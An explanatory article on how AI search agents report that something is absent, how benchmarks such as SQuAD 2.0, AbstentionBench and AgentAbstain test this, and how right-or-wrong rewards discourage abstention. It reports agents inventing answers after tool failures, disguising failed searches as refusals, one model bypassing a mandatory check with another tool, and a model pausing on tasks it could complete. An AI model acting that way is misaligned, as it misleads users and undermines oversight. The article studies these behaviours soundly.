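# Training and testing AI systems to report that something is absent

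## What it means to report that something is absent

A null report is an answer stating that a search found nothing, or that the thing sought is not there. People ask AI systems to search for many things, such as a fact on the web, a file on a company drive, a bug in a program, or a citation that supports an argument. Sometimes the thing does not exist, and a null report is the right answer. For example, a developer who has inherited a web application might ask a coding assistant for the function that ends a user's session after an hour of inactivity. No such function exists, and sessions in this application never expire. The assistant's search returns ten passages about logins, cookies and timers. The assistant can reply that it found no such function. If it instead presents the closest match as the answer, such as a function that closes idle database connections, the developer may go on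 believing that sessions expire.

An assistant of this kind runs on a language model, a program that learns patterns from an enormous amount of text and writes by predicting what comes next. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the memory stored in the model's weights during training and the memory provided by the text it is given when it answers a question. Training is a poor source for a private codebase that changes every day, so software has to fetch the relevant code, which is called retrieval. The software picks passages from a stored collection, the index, and gives them to the model to answer from. Semantic search picks the passages closest in meaning to the query, while the older command grep looks for exact strings in the files as they currently are.

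A search agent is a language model that calls the search tool itself, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. One tool description, printed in *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), suggests queries such as "where session token expiry is validated" and sets a default of ten results, which the model can change. Almost any query has a closest passage. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) points out that search tools therefore return their top passages even when the index holds no answer, and that these results look just like results that do contain one. The ten passages in the developer's case are therefore not evidence that the function exists.

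### Four situations that look alike

"Nothing found" can have four quite different causes, and each justifies a different statement.

| What happened | In the developer's case | Statement it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| The thing never existed | Nobody wrote the function | "It does not exist" |
| It exists, but not in this collection | The function sits in a separate library outside the index | "It is not here" |
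| It is in the collection, but the search missed it | The function has the name `reap_idle`, which the query did not match | "I did not find it" |
| The tool failed | The search server timed out | "I could not look" |

An agent cannot directly observe which row describes its situation. It has a record of its searches, and that record determines how strong a statement it can make.

Saying "It does not exist" requires the most evidence. That evidence may be obtainable for a single codebase, where someone can read every file, but rarely for the world at large. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on made-up concepts, treats a concept as non-existent if it appears nowhere in a large collection of web text. That rule can wrongly count real concepts as non-existent if the collection lacks them or if people coined them after its 2023 cutoff.

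To report that something is absent, a system needs evidence that is complete and covers the full scope of the question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether any paper at a conference, across all tracks, had a certain phrase in its title. Three versions of the example show the same list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is "unknown". If it is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is "no". If it is the complete index of the main track only, the answer is "unknown" again, because the index leaves out the other tracks. Database researchers make a related distinction between closed-world assumptions, under which a missing fact counts as false, and open-world assumptions, under which it stays unknown.

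Models often get this wrong. Min and colleagues built pairs of cases that had the same question and listed facts and differed only in coverage. Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" in 41% of the cases where the coverage did not justify it, Qwen3.5-9B in 37% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. Spelling out the rule cut Haiku's unjustified denials to 13%, but its needless "unknown" answers rose from 12% to 20%. These are small models, and the strongest models may do better.

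Coverage also depends on when the index was built, so a function that a colleague added this morning can be in the repository but missing from the index.

When the thing is in the collection and the search missed it, the stronger statements are false and only "I did not find it" is true. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues sorted the failures of code-search agents by type and counted the answers that denied the existence of the requested code. These made up 14.9% of the failures with semantic search. With agents that delegated the exploration to a sub-agent using grep-like commands, they made up 8.5%. (Both are shares of failed runs, so the share of all answers is lower.)

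Tool failure is a different case because no search took place. Song's *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses "no outage" when it cannot reach the monitoring data. Song recommends tagging each lookup as resolved, empty, failed or stale, and never turning an empty or failed lookup into a default such as zero. Whether an empty result counts as a real negative then depends on what the source covers, the same condition that Min and colleagues set. Song proposes this as an engineering rule and has not tested it in a controlled experiment. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) does provide evidence of the problem, reporting that 6 to 26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident fabrication. Someone told "the data is unavailable" can try again later or look elsewhere, but an invented figure gives them no reason to.

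### Abstention and refusal

Abstention means declining to give an answer or make a change. "I don't know" is an abstention, and it is weaker than a claim that the thing does not exist. A developer who is told that the application has no session timeout will probably write one, whereas a developer who is told "I don't know" still has to look for it. Song also distinguishes abstention from passing the decision to a responsible person and from asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request. The coding assistant might reasonably ask whether "session" means the login or the database connection before it reports anything missing.

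Refusing a request on grounds of harm is different from reporting that something is absent. An assistant that declines to find instructions for a weapon has not said whether they exist. A model misleads the user, however, when it presents a failed search as a refusal. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, describe a model that asks a banking tool for an account balance and gets back garbled characters. An honest report would say that the result was unreadable. A model that replies "I am not able to access account balances" also gives no balance, but its reason is false, because the tool exists to supply balances. Sethi and colleagues class such replies as dishonest, along with invented balances. I think the practical harm is that the customer concludes the information is off limits when a second attempt might have produced it.

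### When failing to find something is evidence that it is absent

A failed search is stronger evidence of absence the more likely the search was to find the thing if it was there. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the thing exists in the place searched. Let r be the recall of the search, the probability that it finds the thing if the thing is there. Assume the search never produces a false hit.

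An empty result can then come about in two ways. Either the thing exists and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − r), or it does not exist, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that it exists after all is the share of the first in the total:

P(exists | nothing found) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Suppose the developer thinks the function is as likely to exist as not, so p = 0.5. If the search has a recall of 0.9, an empty result leaves a probability of 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%, that the function exists. With a recall of 0.5, the probability is 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%, which is too high to say flatly that it does not exist. If the developer had good reason to be 95% sure of the function, even the search with a recall of 0.9 leaves a probability of about 66%. A tool that failed has a recall of zero, so an empty result from it leaves p unchanged.

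The same reasoning helped to find Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they used four unsuccessful searches to map where to look next. They lowered the probability of each location according to how likely the earlier searches were to have detected a wreck there, which raised the probability of poorly searched places. The next search found the wreck within a week, in April 2011. Nobody doubted that the wreck existed, so a failed search could only change the estimate of where it was. An agent that fails to find a function also has to consider that the function may not exist.

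In practice, r is the hard quantity to estimate, because it depends on both the search tool and the model that reads the results. If the tool returns the right passage 90% of the time and the model recognises it 80% of the time, the combined recall is 72%. An agent searching the open web also gets no signal that its search is complete. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 900 research tasks, treats the decision to stop as a separate skill because the agent must distinguish "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist."

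Searching again helps if the new search could succeed where the last one failed. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model an agent that can keep searching old records or ask a person. They assume that each attempt succeeds independently if the information is there. Under that assumption, the probability of missing something that exists falls from 1 − r in one search to (1 − r)^k over k searches. If p and r are both 0.5, the probability that the thing exists is 33% after one failure, 20% after two and 11% after three.

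Nearly identical queries tend to fail for the same reason, so they aren't independent evidence that something is absent. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a commercial people-search service that returned 28,417 records for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", with no error in either case. After empty results like this, models seldom tried another value, and when they did, they tried synonyms. One model tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity" and got zero results each time, because the term the service accepted was "it". None of the 11 retries in the experiment recovered a result, and in 41% of the 94 runs that ended on an empty result, the model told the user that there were no such people. Eleven retries is a small sample, but the reason they failed is clear enough. Searching for three synonyms that the service doesn't recognize gives little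 more evidence than searching for one. A search that could fail for a different reason gives stronger evidence, such as grep after semantic search, a listing of every file, or the same query without the filter.

### False finds, false nulls and outcome rewards

A search agent can be wrong in two directions.

| | The thing exists and could have been found | The thing is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports a find** | Correct find | False find (false positive) |
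| **Agent reports that nothing is there** | False null (false negative) | Correct null report |

False nulls lower recall, the share of existing items that the agent finds. False finds lower precision, the share of reported finds that are correct. Pointing to the wrong function when the right one exists also lowers precision, but it is not a false find, because there was something to find.

The table records only whether the report was right, and a null report can be right by luck. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) therefore scores the search as well as the answer. On questions about whether something happened, 70% of the score depends on how the agent searched, including whether it checked the places where the evidence should have been. In one case, an agent said that a page did not exist in a company's records, but the page did exist and the agent had never opened it. Two other language models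 graded this reply without seeing the record of the search, and gave it 0.9 and 0.85 out of 1.

Much training also scores only the final answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the expected one. If every training question has an answer, a guess is sometimes rewarded, but "unknown" never is. Chandradevan and colleagues tested Search-R1, a model trained to search with this kind of reward, on questions after removing the passages that answered them from the index. It never abstained, and between 94% and 97% of its answers were wrong. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model of similar size, abstained on 12 to 15% of the same questions and was wrong about four times in five. The two models differ in more than their rewards,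 so the comparison cannot isolate the reward's effect.

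## How tests make sure that the thing is missing

An agent that finds nothing has to infer from its own searches that the thing is missing, but a person who builds a test needs to be more certain, because a wrong label would cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Test builders can be more certain if they create the absence themselves or start from material that someone has already checked.

### Writing questions that a text does not answer

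Absence is easiest to establish in a short text, because a person can read all of it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) describes SQuAD 2.0, a reading test for AI systems built on this basis. In the original SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could do well by picking whichever phrase seemed most related to the question. For the new version, paid online workers read each paragraph and wrote up to five questions that it did not answer. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against whale hunting, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, and a careless reader could answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

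The workers wrote 53,775 of these questions. About half of the wrong answers that systems and people gave to them exactly matched the plausible phrases. Software-generated questions were much easier to spot. The best system of the time scored 67.6 out of 100 on the development set with human-written questions, 83.0 when software paired questions with the wrong paragraphs, and 89.6 when it swapped words in existing questions.

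Wrong labels are the main weakness of this method. When Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of the unanswerable questions by hand, they found that 7 had an answer. A system that answers one of those correctly gets no credit. The wording can also reveal that a question has no answer. In 9% of the checked questions the worker had added or removed a negation, and in 20% had used an antonym. A system that trains on thousands of such questions could learn that "never" often means "no answer" and ignore the paragraph.

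The best system in the 2018 paper scored 66 on the final test, against 89.5 for people. By 2019, a system trained on machine-written unanswerable questions had reached 83, according to the survey *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021). The machine-written questions also improved. A hand check of 200 candidates from the software presented in *AGent* (2023) found only 3 that had an answer.

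### Deleting the evidence

A tester can also take a question that has an answer and delete the answer from the collection, as Chandradevan and colleagues did with their search index. The same question, asked before the deletion, serves as a case where the answer is present.

The usual problem is leftover copies of whatever was removed. If a tester deletes a function from a codebase to see whether an assistant will report that it is missing, the documentation may still describe the function, and an old folder may contain a second version. An exact-string search for the deleted text will miss a paraphrase. But the tester, unlike the assistant, knows the answer and therefore what to look for.

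The model may also know the answer from training. If a tester deletes every passage about a famous novel and asks who wrote it, most models will name the author anyway. That is a good answer if the user just wanted the name but a false find if the question was what the collection contains, so the tester has to specify in the instructions which is meant. Testers can also ask each question without the collection first and drop the ones the model answers from memory. Made-up concepts such as those in *PhantomBench* avoid the problem, though the tester then has to make sure nobody else uses the name.

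Deletion can also leave visible damage. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science problems by cutting everything before the final question. This can leave a question like "How much does she spend in total?", which is plainly incomplete. The models they tested often invented the missing details anyway, so an obvious gap can still be a useful test, though it is an easier one than a collection that looks complete.

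### Clean material, missing attachments and disabled tools

Some tests use material in which a known problem has been fixed. FixedBench, for instance, gives coding agents software issues that developers have already resolved. This ensures only that those particular issues are absent. Most large programs contain other bugs, so an agent asked to "find the bugs in this file" may report a real bug that nobody had recorded, and the test will count it as a false positive. Testers can avoid this by asking about one specific bug or by having a person check every reported bug.

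Leaving out an attachment, such as the image a question refers to, takes less work, and the label is almost certain to be right. Disabling a tool is just as easy, but the honest answer is then "I could not look."

Both methods can make the absence too easy to notice, for example when an error message spells out the problem. Disabling a tool can also leave another way to do the task. If that way is legitimate, the task is still possible and the label is wrong. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 got around a checking tool by using a different one. That check was mandatory, so the agent should have stopped.

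### Why every absent case needs a matching present case

A program that replies "not found" to every request gets a perfect score on cases where the thing is absent. Adding cases where it is present lowers the score, but the score can still be fairly high. On SQuAD 2.0, a system that never answers scores 48.9, because 48.9% of the test questions have no answer. The best system in 2018 scored only about 17 points higher.

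Matched pairs of tasks make a stricter test. AgentAbstain, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, has 263 pairs for agents that use tools. The tasks run in 42 simulated environments, with tools for things like sending email or transferring money. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change to the instruction, the environment or the tools. The agent should do one task and either decline the other or ask for clarification. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a policy presentation is the approved 2024 draft and then write a briefing from it. In the version where it should stop, the file's own data gives the year as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025.

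The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts scores 0%, and so does one that always declines. An agent that declines at random with probability q, whatever the task, gets both versions right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

Software generated all the pairs, so the labels for both versions in each pair needed checking. For the version that the agent should complete, a program ran the planned steps and rejected the pair if they failed. For the other version, a second language model looked for reasons the agent could go ahead after all. Three people then reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94 and 98 of them as well designed.

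The 17 models had a mean paired accuracy of 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and held back on 59.1% of those they should not have completed. Newer versions of these models have since come out, so the top scores may now be higher.

The eight reasons for stopping include ambiguous requests and high stakes, so only part of the test concerns missing things. Agents did best when a necessary tool was absent from the start, with an average paired accuracy of 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7% when a tool was missing but 49.2% when one broke during the task.

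AgentAbstain also separates stopping from reporting. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took no harmful action but never told the user that it was declining. A user waiting for a search result could not tell from such silence that nothing was found. Liu and colleagues count these runs as failures.

### What counts as a correct answer

Most tests of this kind score abstention rather than the claim that something does not exist. AbstentionBench is a good example. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, into a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds:

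- questions to which nobody knows the answer
- questions that rest on a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training
- questions that depend on personal opinion
- questions about a situation with key details missing
- questions whose intent is unclear

Only the questions with false premises come close to a search for something that does not exist. Even on those questions, "I don't know" earns the same credit as explaining that the premise is false, because any reply that expresses uncertainty or adds caveats counts as an abstention. A small language model classifies the replies, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

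SQuAD 2.0 comes closer to scoring a real report of absence. The system is given a whole paragraph, and the "no answer" label means that the answer is not in it. AgentAbstain accepts either a refusal or a request for clarification.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made little difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answers. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped models abstain when they should, with little increase in needless abstentions.

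All of those models are now out of date, and later results are more mixed. Liu and colleagues compared successive generations and found that correct abstention rose by 13 percentage points in Claude models and 22 in Gemini models. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining. The 2025 results therefore describe one generation of models, and a newer model could do better or worse.

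### Scoring finds and null reports

The four outcomes of a search give two error rates. The false-find rate is the share of absent cases in which the system reports a find. The false-null rate is the share of present cases in which it reports that nothing is there. A system that always answers "not found" has a false-find rate of 0% and a false-null rate of 100%, so it is easy to spot when both rates are reported.

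Researchers often want a single number instead. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, propose one for search agents, which they call RA-F1, for "reliability-aware F1". They count correct answers (N_c), wrong answers (N_w) and abstentions (N_r), and build the score from two others:

- Accuracy = N_c / (N_c + N_w + N_r), the share of all questions that the system answers correctly.
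- Precision = N_c / (N_c + N_w), the share of its answers that are correct.
- RA-F1 = 2 × precision × accuracy / (precision + accuracy), the harmonic mean of the two.

A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so a system can't get a high score by guessing at everything or by rarely answering. Problems arise when some of the things are really absent. For example, suppose a test has 50 present and 50 absent cases, and every find a system reports in a present case is correct.

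| System | False-find rate | False-null rate | Accuracy | Precision | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cautious: misses 10 present items, invents nothing | 0% | 20% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Eager: finds all 50 present items, invents 20 more | 40% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Always reports a find | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always says "not found" | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | undefined | 0.00 |

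The perfect system scores only 0.67 because its 50 correct null reports count as abstentions, which add nothing to N_c and limit its accuracy to 0.5. The eager system scores slightly higher than the cautious one, even though it made up 20 finds.

Substituting the definitions into the formula gives RA-F1 = 2N_c / (N_total + N_c + N_w), where N_total is the number of questions. Abstentions count only toward N_total, so a correct null report and a false null have the same effect on the score. This matters less on a test where every question has an answer, because a perfect system would score 1. On a test with absent cases, the two error rates are more informative.

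"Accuracy" and "precision" also mean different things in different tests. SQuAD 2.0 gives full credit for abstaining on an unanswerable question, so a perfect system would score 100. In AbstentionBench, precision is the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A model with high recall in this sense rarely answers when it shouldn't, but this recall doesn't measure how many existing things the model can find.

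### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

The most regularly updated figures on guessing come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience test covers facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the model has to answer from memory. Every question has one correct answer, so the test contains no questions whose answer is missing. It measures whether a model admits that it does not know something that others know.

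The instructions make the right behaviour fairly plain. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a prompt from the test, which tells the model to admit when it does not know because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer." Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the hallucination rate as

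incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 2 partly right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 18, its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%, although it gave wrong answers to 20% of all the questions.

The latest figures vary widely. The first three rows below come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page as of 1 November 2026. The GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published on 17 November 2026.

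| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% |
| Command A+ | 14% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Both figures come from an older set of questions. The current set leaves out questions that had become too easy, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% on it does not show that the newer model guesses more than GPT-6 Astra.

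A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. One that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, just as one that always reported absence would pass a test with only absent cases. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes accuracy and a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Even by net score, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a model that never answered would have ranked fourth of 36 in the original 2025 test, because it would have scored 0 and nearly all the others gave more wrong answers than right ones.

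On 1 November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which works out to a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Fable gave more correct answers than Gemini, but also more than four times as many wrong ones.

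## The view that scoring teaches models to guess

A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank Fable above Gemini without showing that Fable also gave more wrong answers. One influential view is that this way of scoring is a main reason models report finding things that are not there. Developers train models to score well and compare them by their scores, and under most scoring rules a guess can earn a point while "I don't know" cannot.

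Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring teaches models to guess. They compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who has forgotten a date should guess, since a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. If two models know the same things, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher on average, although people would rather rely on the first.

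Under this scoring, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while an abstention earns 0. The argument has force because this scoring is so common. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which asks for fixes to real software bugs and checks whether each fix passes the tests. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains invented details.

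They conclude that new tests for hallucinations (plausible false statements) will not be enough, because a model that learned to admit uncertainty would do well on those tests but lose points on nearly all the others. They instead want to change how the main benchmarks are scored. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later published a version in the journal *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

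Giving the model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess. If the search turns up nothing convincing, a guess still scores at least as well as abstaining. In the developer's case, the assistant loses no points by guessing which function closes idle database connections, and it gains a point if the grader accepts the guess.

### When a guess is worth the risk

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose that a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. If the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, answering is worth on average

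p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

This is more than 0, the value of abstaining, only if

p > λ / (1 + λ).

The table applies the rule to four penalties and shows what happens to a model that guesses with a 30% chance of being right.

| Penalty λ | Answering pays if p is above | Average score of a guess with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.30 |
| 0.1 | 9% | +0.23 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 |

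The first row shows right-or-wrong scoring, which has no penalty for errors. Even a small penalty discourages the least likely guesses, but the penalty must be three points per error before a model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure.

Kalai and colleagues use the same rule in reverse. They start from the confidence t that a test should demand and set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. For t = 0.75, their 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. They also want the question to state the threshold, as some human exams have done, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is.

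The argument so far concerns "I don't know", and a null report is a slightly different case. The proof by Kalai and colleagues assumes that some answer to each question would earn the point. If a test asks about a function that does not exist and accepts "there is no such function", the null report earns the point. Let q be the probability that the function is absent. Reporting a find now has to beat an expected score of q rather than 0, which it does only if p > (q + λ)/(1 + λ). With no penalty, the condition becomes p > q. An assistant that gives its closest match a 20% chance of being right, and a 60% chance that the function doesn't exist, should then report that it doesn't exist. If every question in the test has an answer, or if null reports earn nothing, the same assistant should report the match.

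Penalising wrong answers is one way to make it worthwhile for a model to report that something is absent. Another is to include cases where the thing is absent and give credit for recognising them, as SQuAD 2.0 does.

### What happens to abstention during training

The most direct evidence comes from *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026), which tested a search agent before and after training. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trained with the method that produced Search-R1. It could search 21 million Wikipedia passages up to four times per question and received three passages each time. The outcome reward required an exact match, and every training question had an answer. The prompt allowed the agent to abstain.

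Yang and colleagues hid the passage that contained the answer. They then searched for other passages that revealed it, hid those too, and dropped any question for which such passages still remained after four rounds. Before training, the model abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, the rate fell to between 3% and 14% across three random seeds. Because they compared a model with its own earlier version, this is much better evidence about the reward than a comparison between Search-R1 and an unrelated model.

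Raising the penalty also had the effect the rule predicts. In a further set of runs, increasing the penalty λ from 0 to 0.2 raised abstention on questions with deleted evidence from 31% to 45%, and lowered accuracy with the evidence in place from about 25% to 21%. Training in these runs also rewarded abstention when the evidence was missing, which is probably why the abstention rate did not collapse even without a penalty.

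The 47% overstates how well the original Qwen2.5-7B recognized missing evidence. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was deleted than when it was intact, so the original Qwen2.5-7B must have abstained on roughly 40% of the questions whose evidence was available. Some of those abstentions may have been honest, because the search had missed the passage. But the model had little ability to distinguish missing evidence from available evidence even before the training, which mostly removed a general readiness to abstain.

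The rule sets how confident a model should be before it answers, so what a better reward could achieve depends on how informative that confidence is. If the model is about as confident when the answer is missing as when it is there, a higher penalty will mostly replace false finds with false nulls.

The prompt also makes a large difference. The released Search-R1 abstained on 0.2% of the deleted-evidence questions with its usual prompt and on 37% with a prompt that allowed abstention. A model that Yang and colleagues trained with exact-match rewards under the prompt that allowed abstention abstained on only 1.4%. A plausible explanation is that training suppresses responses that the model tries and gets no reward for. Search-R1's own training prompt did not offer abstention as an option, so the model may rarely have abstained during training, which would have left few chances for training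 to suppress it.

#### Mathematics problems with missing information

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar fall in mathematics. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earned 0. In this standard version of the training, every problem had a solution.

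They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. One consisted of word problems that people had labelled unanswerable, one of factual questions such as where all aliens live, and one of competition problems that another model, o3-mini, had edited to make unsolvable. In one edited problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. o3-mini had removed the statement that the numbers start at 1. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

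Refusals fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Testing the four models on three question sets gave twelve refusal rates after training, of which eleven were below 10% and the other was 16%. When Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on them, most of the rates rose sharply, which suggests that the lack of a reward for refusing was at least part of the cause.

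The test counts only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box as a refusal, so it would count a model that explained what was missing and then gave a conditional answer as hallucinating. It also tests whether a model notices a gap in a problem, which may be easier or harder than noticing a gap in search results. Still, the same kind of reward had the same effect in a different field.

#### Reasoning models

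AbstentionBench adds evidence from larger models, but its headline result is less direct evidence about rewards than it seems. The 24% average drop in abstention comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Both reasoning models were trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek R1. R1 had been through reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, but these two had not. They may have learned from R1's solutions to always finish with an answer, or this tendency may come from the kind of problem they were trained on.

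Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the models learned to imitate good answers and then learned from preferences between pairs of answers. It got worse in the last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that software can check. The pattern was the same in the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions. The exception was questions with missing details, where abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage. Rewards cannot explain a drop during imitation, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples contained few such questions.

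They also varied how long the models could reason before answering. With more reasoning, s1.1 became more accurate, but its abstention either stayed flat or declined, depending on the test. The model's training was the same in each case, so the amount of reasoning can affect abstention independently of training.

### Agent benchmarks that give no credit for pausing

The same argument applies to agents that act as well as answer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, use the term "compliance bias" for the incentive to proceed when an agent lacks the information or permission to do so safely. They find it in several well-known benchmarks:

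- In the database tasks of AgentBench, the grader looks only at the final state of the table. An agent that guesses a missing record number correctly scores the same as one that checked it.
- In WebArena, an agent that spends extra turns checking a web page may run out of steps and score nothing.
- In GAIA, only the final answer counts.

They also cite an observation that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

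*Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) measured the size of this incentive on one leaderboard, the multi-turn part of BFCL, which tests how well models call software tools. The simulated user follows a fixed script, so an agent that asks a question gets no answer. Adding one line to the prompt that pushed models towards acting raised their official scores by 13.5 to 23.5 points but did not measurably improve their decisions about when to act. A line that pushed them away from acting improved those decisions but lowered the official score in three of four categories.

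That is strong evidence that the leaderboard rewards acting, but it comes from changing prompts rather than training. It shows what a developer would gain by making a model more likely to act, but it doesn't show that any developer has done so.

Coding benchmarks have a similar gap. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that a score based on the final outcome cannot distinguish an agent that stopped at the right moment from one that kept going blindly. Its own test, ImpasseBench, introduces a fault into an otherwise solvable repair task, then grades when the agent stops, whether it tampers with anything, and whether its report explains the obstacle. Other recent tests, including AgentAbstain and FixedBench, also score restraint, although Liu and colleagues note that most earlier ones cover only one kind of situation. The criticism therefore still applies to the best-known benchmarks, but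 no longer to all benchmarks.

Some benchmarks make the opposite error and reward models for not answering. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian mention a finding that an agent which returned only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, higher than GPT-4o.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's own experiment also fits poorly with a simple version of the view. They gave seven models 120 simulated tasks in which the agent should have paused and 24 in which the user had supplied everything necessary. Without special instructions, Llama 3.1 8B paused on 51% of the first group and completed 92% of the second, as expected of a model that learned to proceed. Claude Opus 4.6 paused on 62% of the first group but completed only 29% of the second. They call this another form of compliance bias, but that seems to stretch the term, since an incentive to proceed should not make a model stop too often. Opus 4.6 may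 have learned its caution from safety training. The exact 29% figure is uncertain because it represents only seven completed tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly.

### Models without this training also invent answers

Right-or-wrong rewards are not the whole explanation, because many models that never received them are also bad at abstaining. In two studies, most of the problem existed before the researchers trained the model. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on only 5% of the deleted-evidence questions before Yang and colleagues gave it any exact-match training, and on 2.8% afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already answered 70% of the unanswerable word problems before Shi and colleagues trained it.

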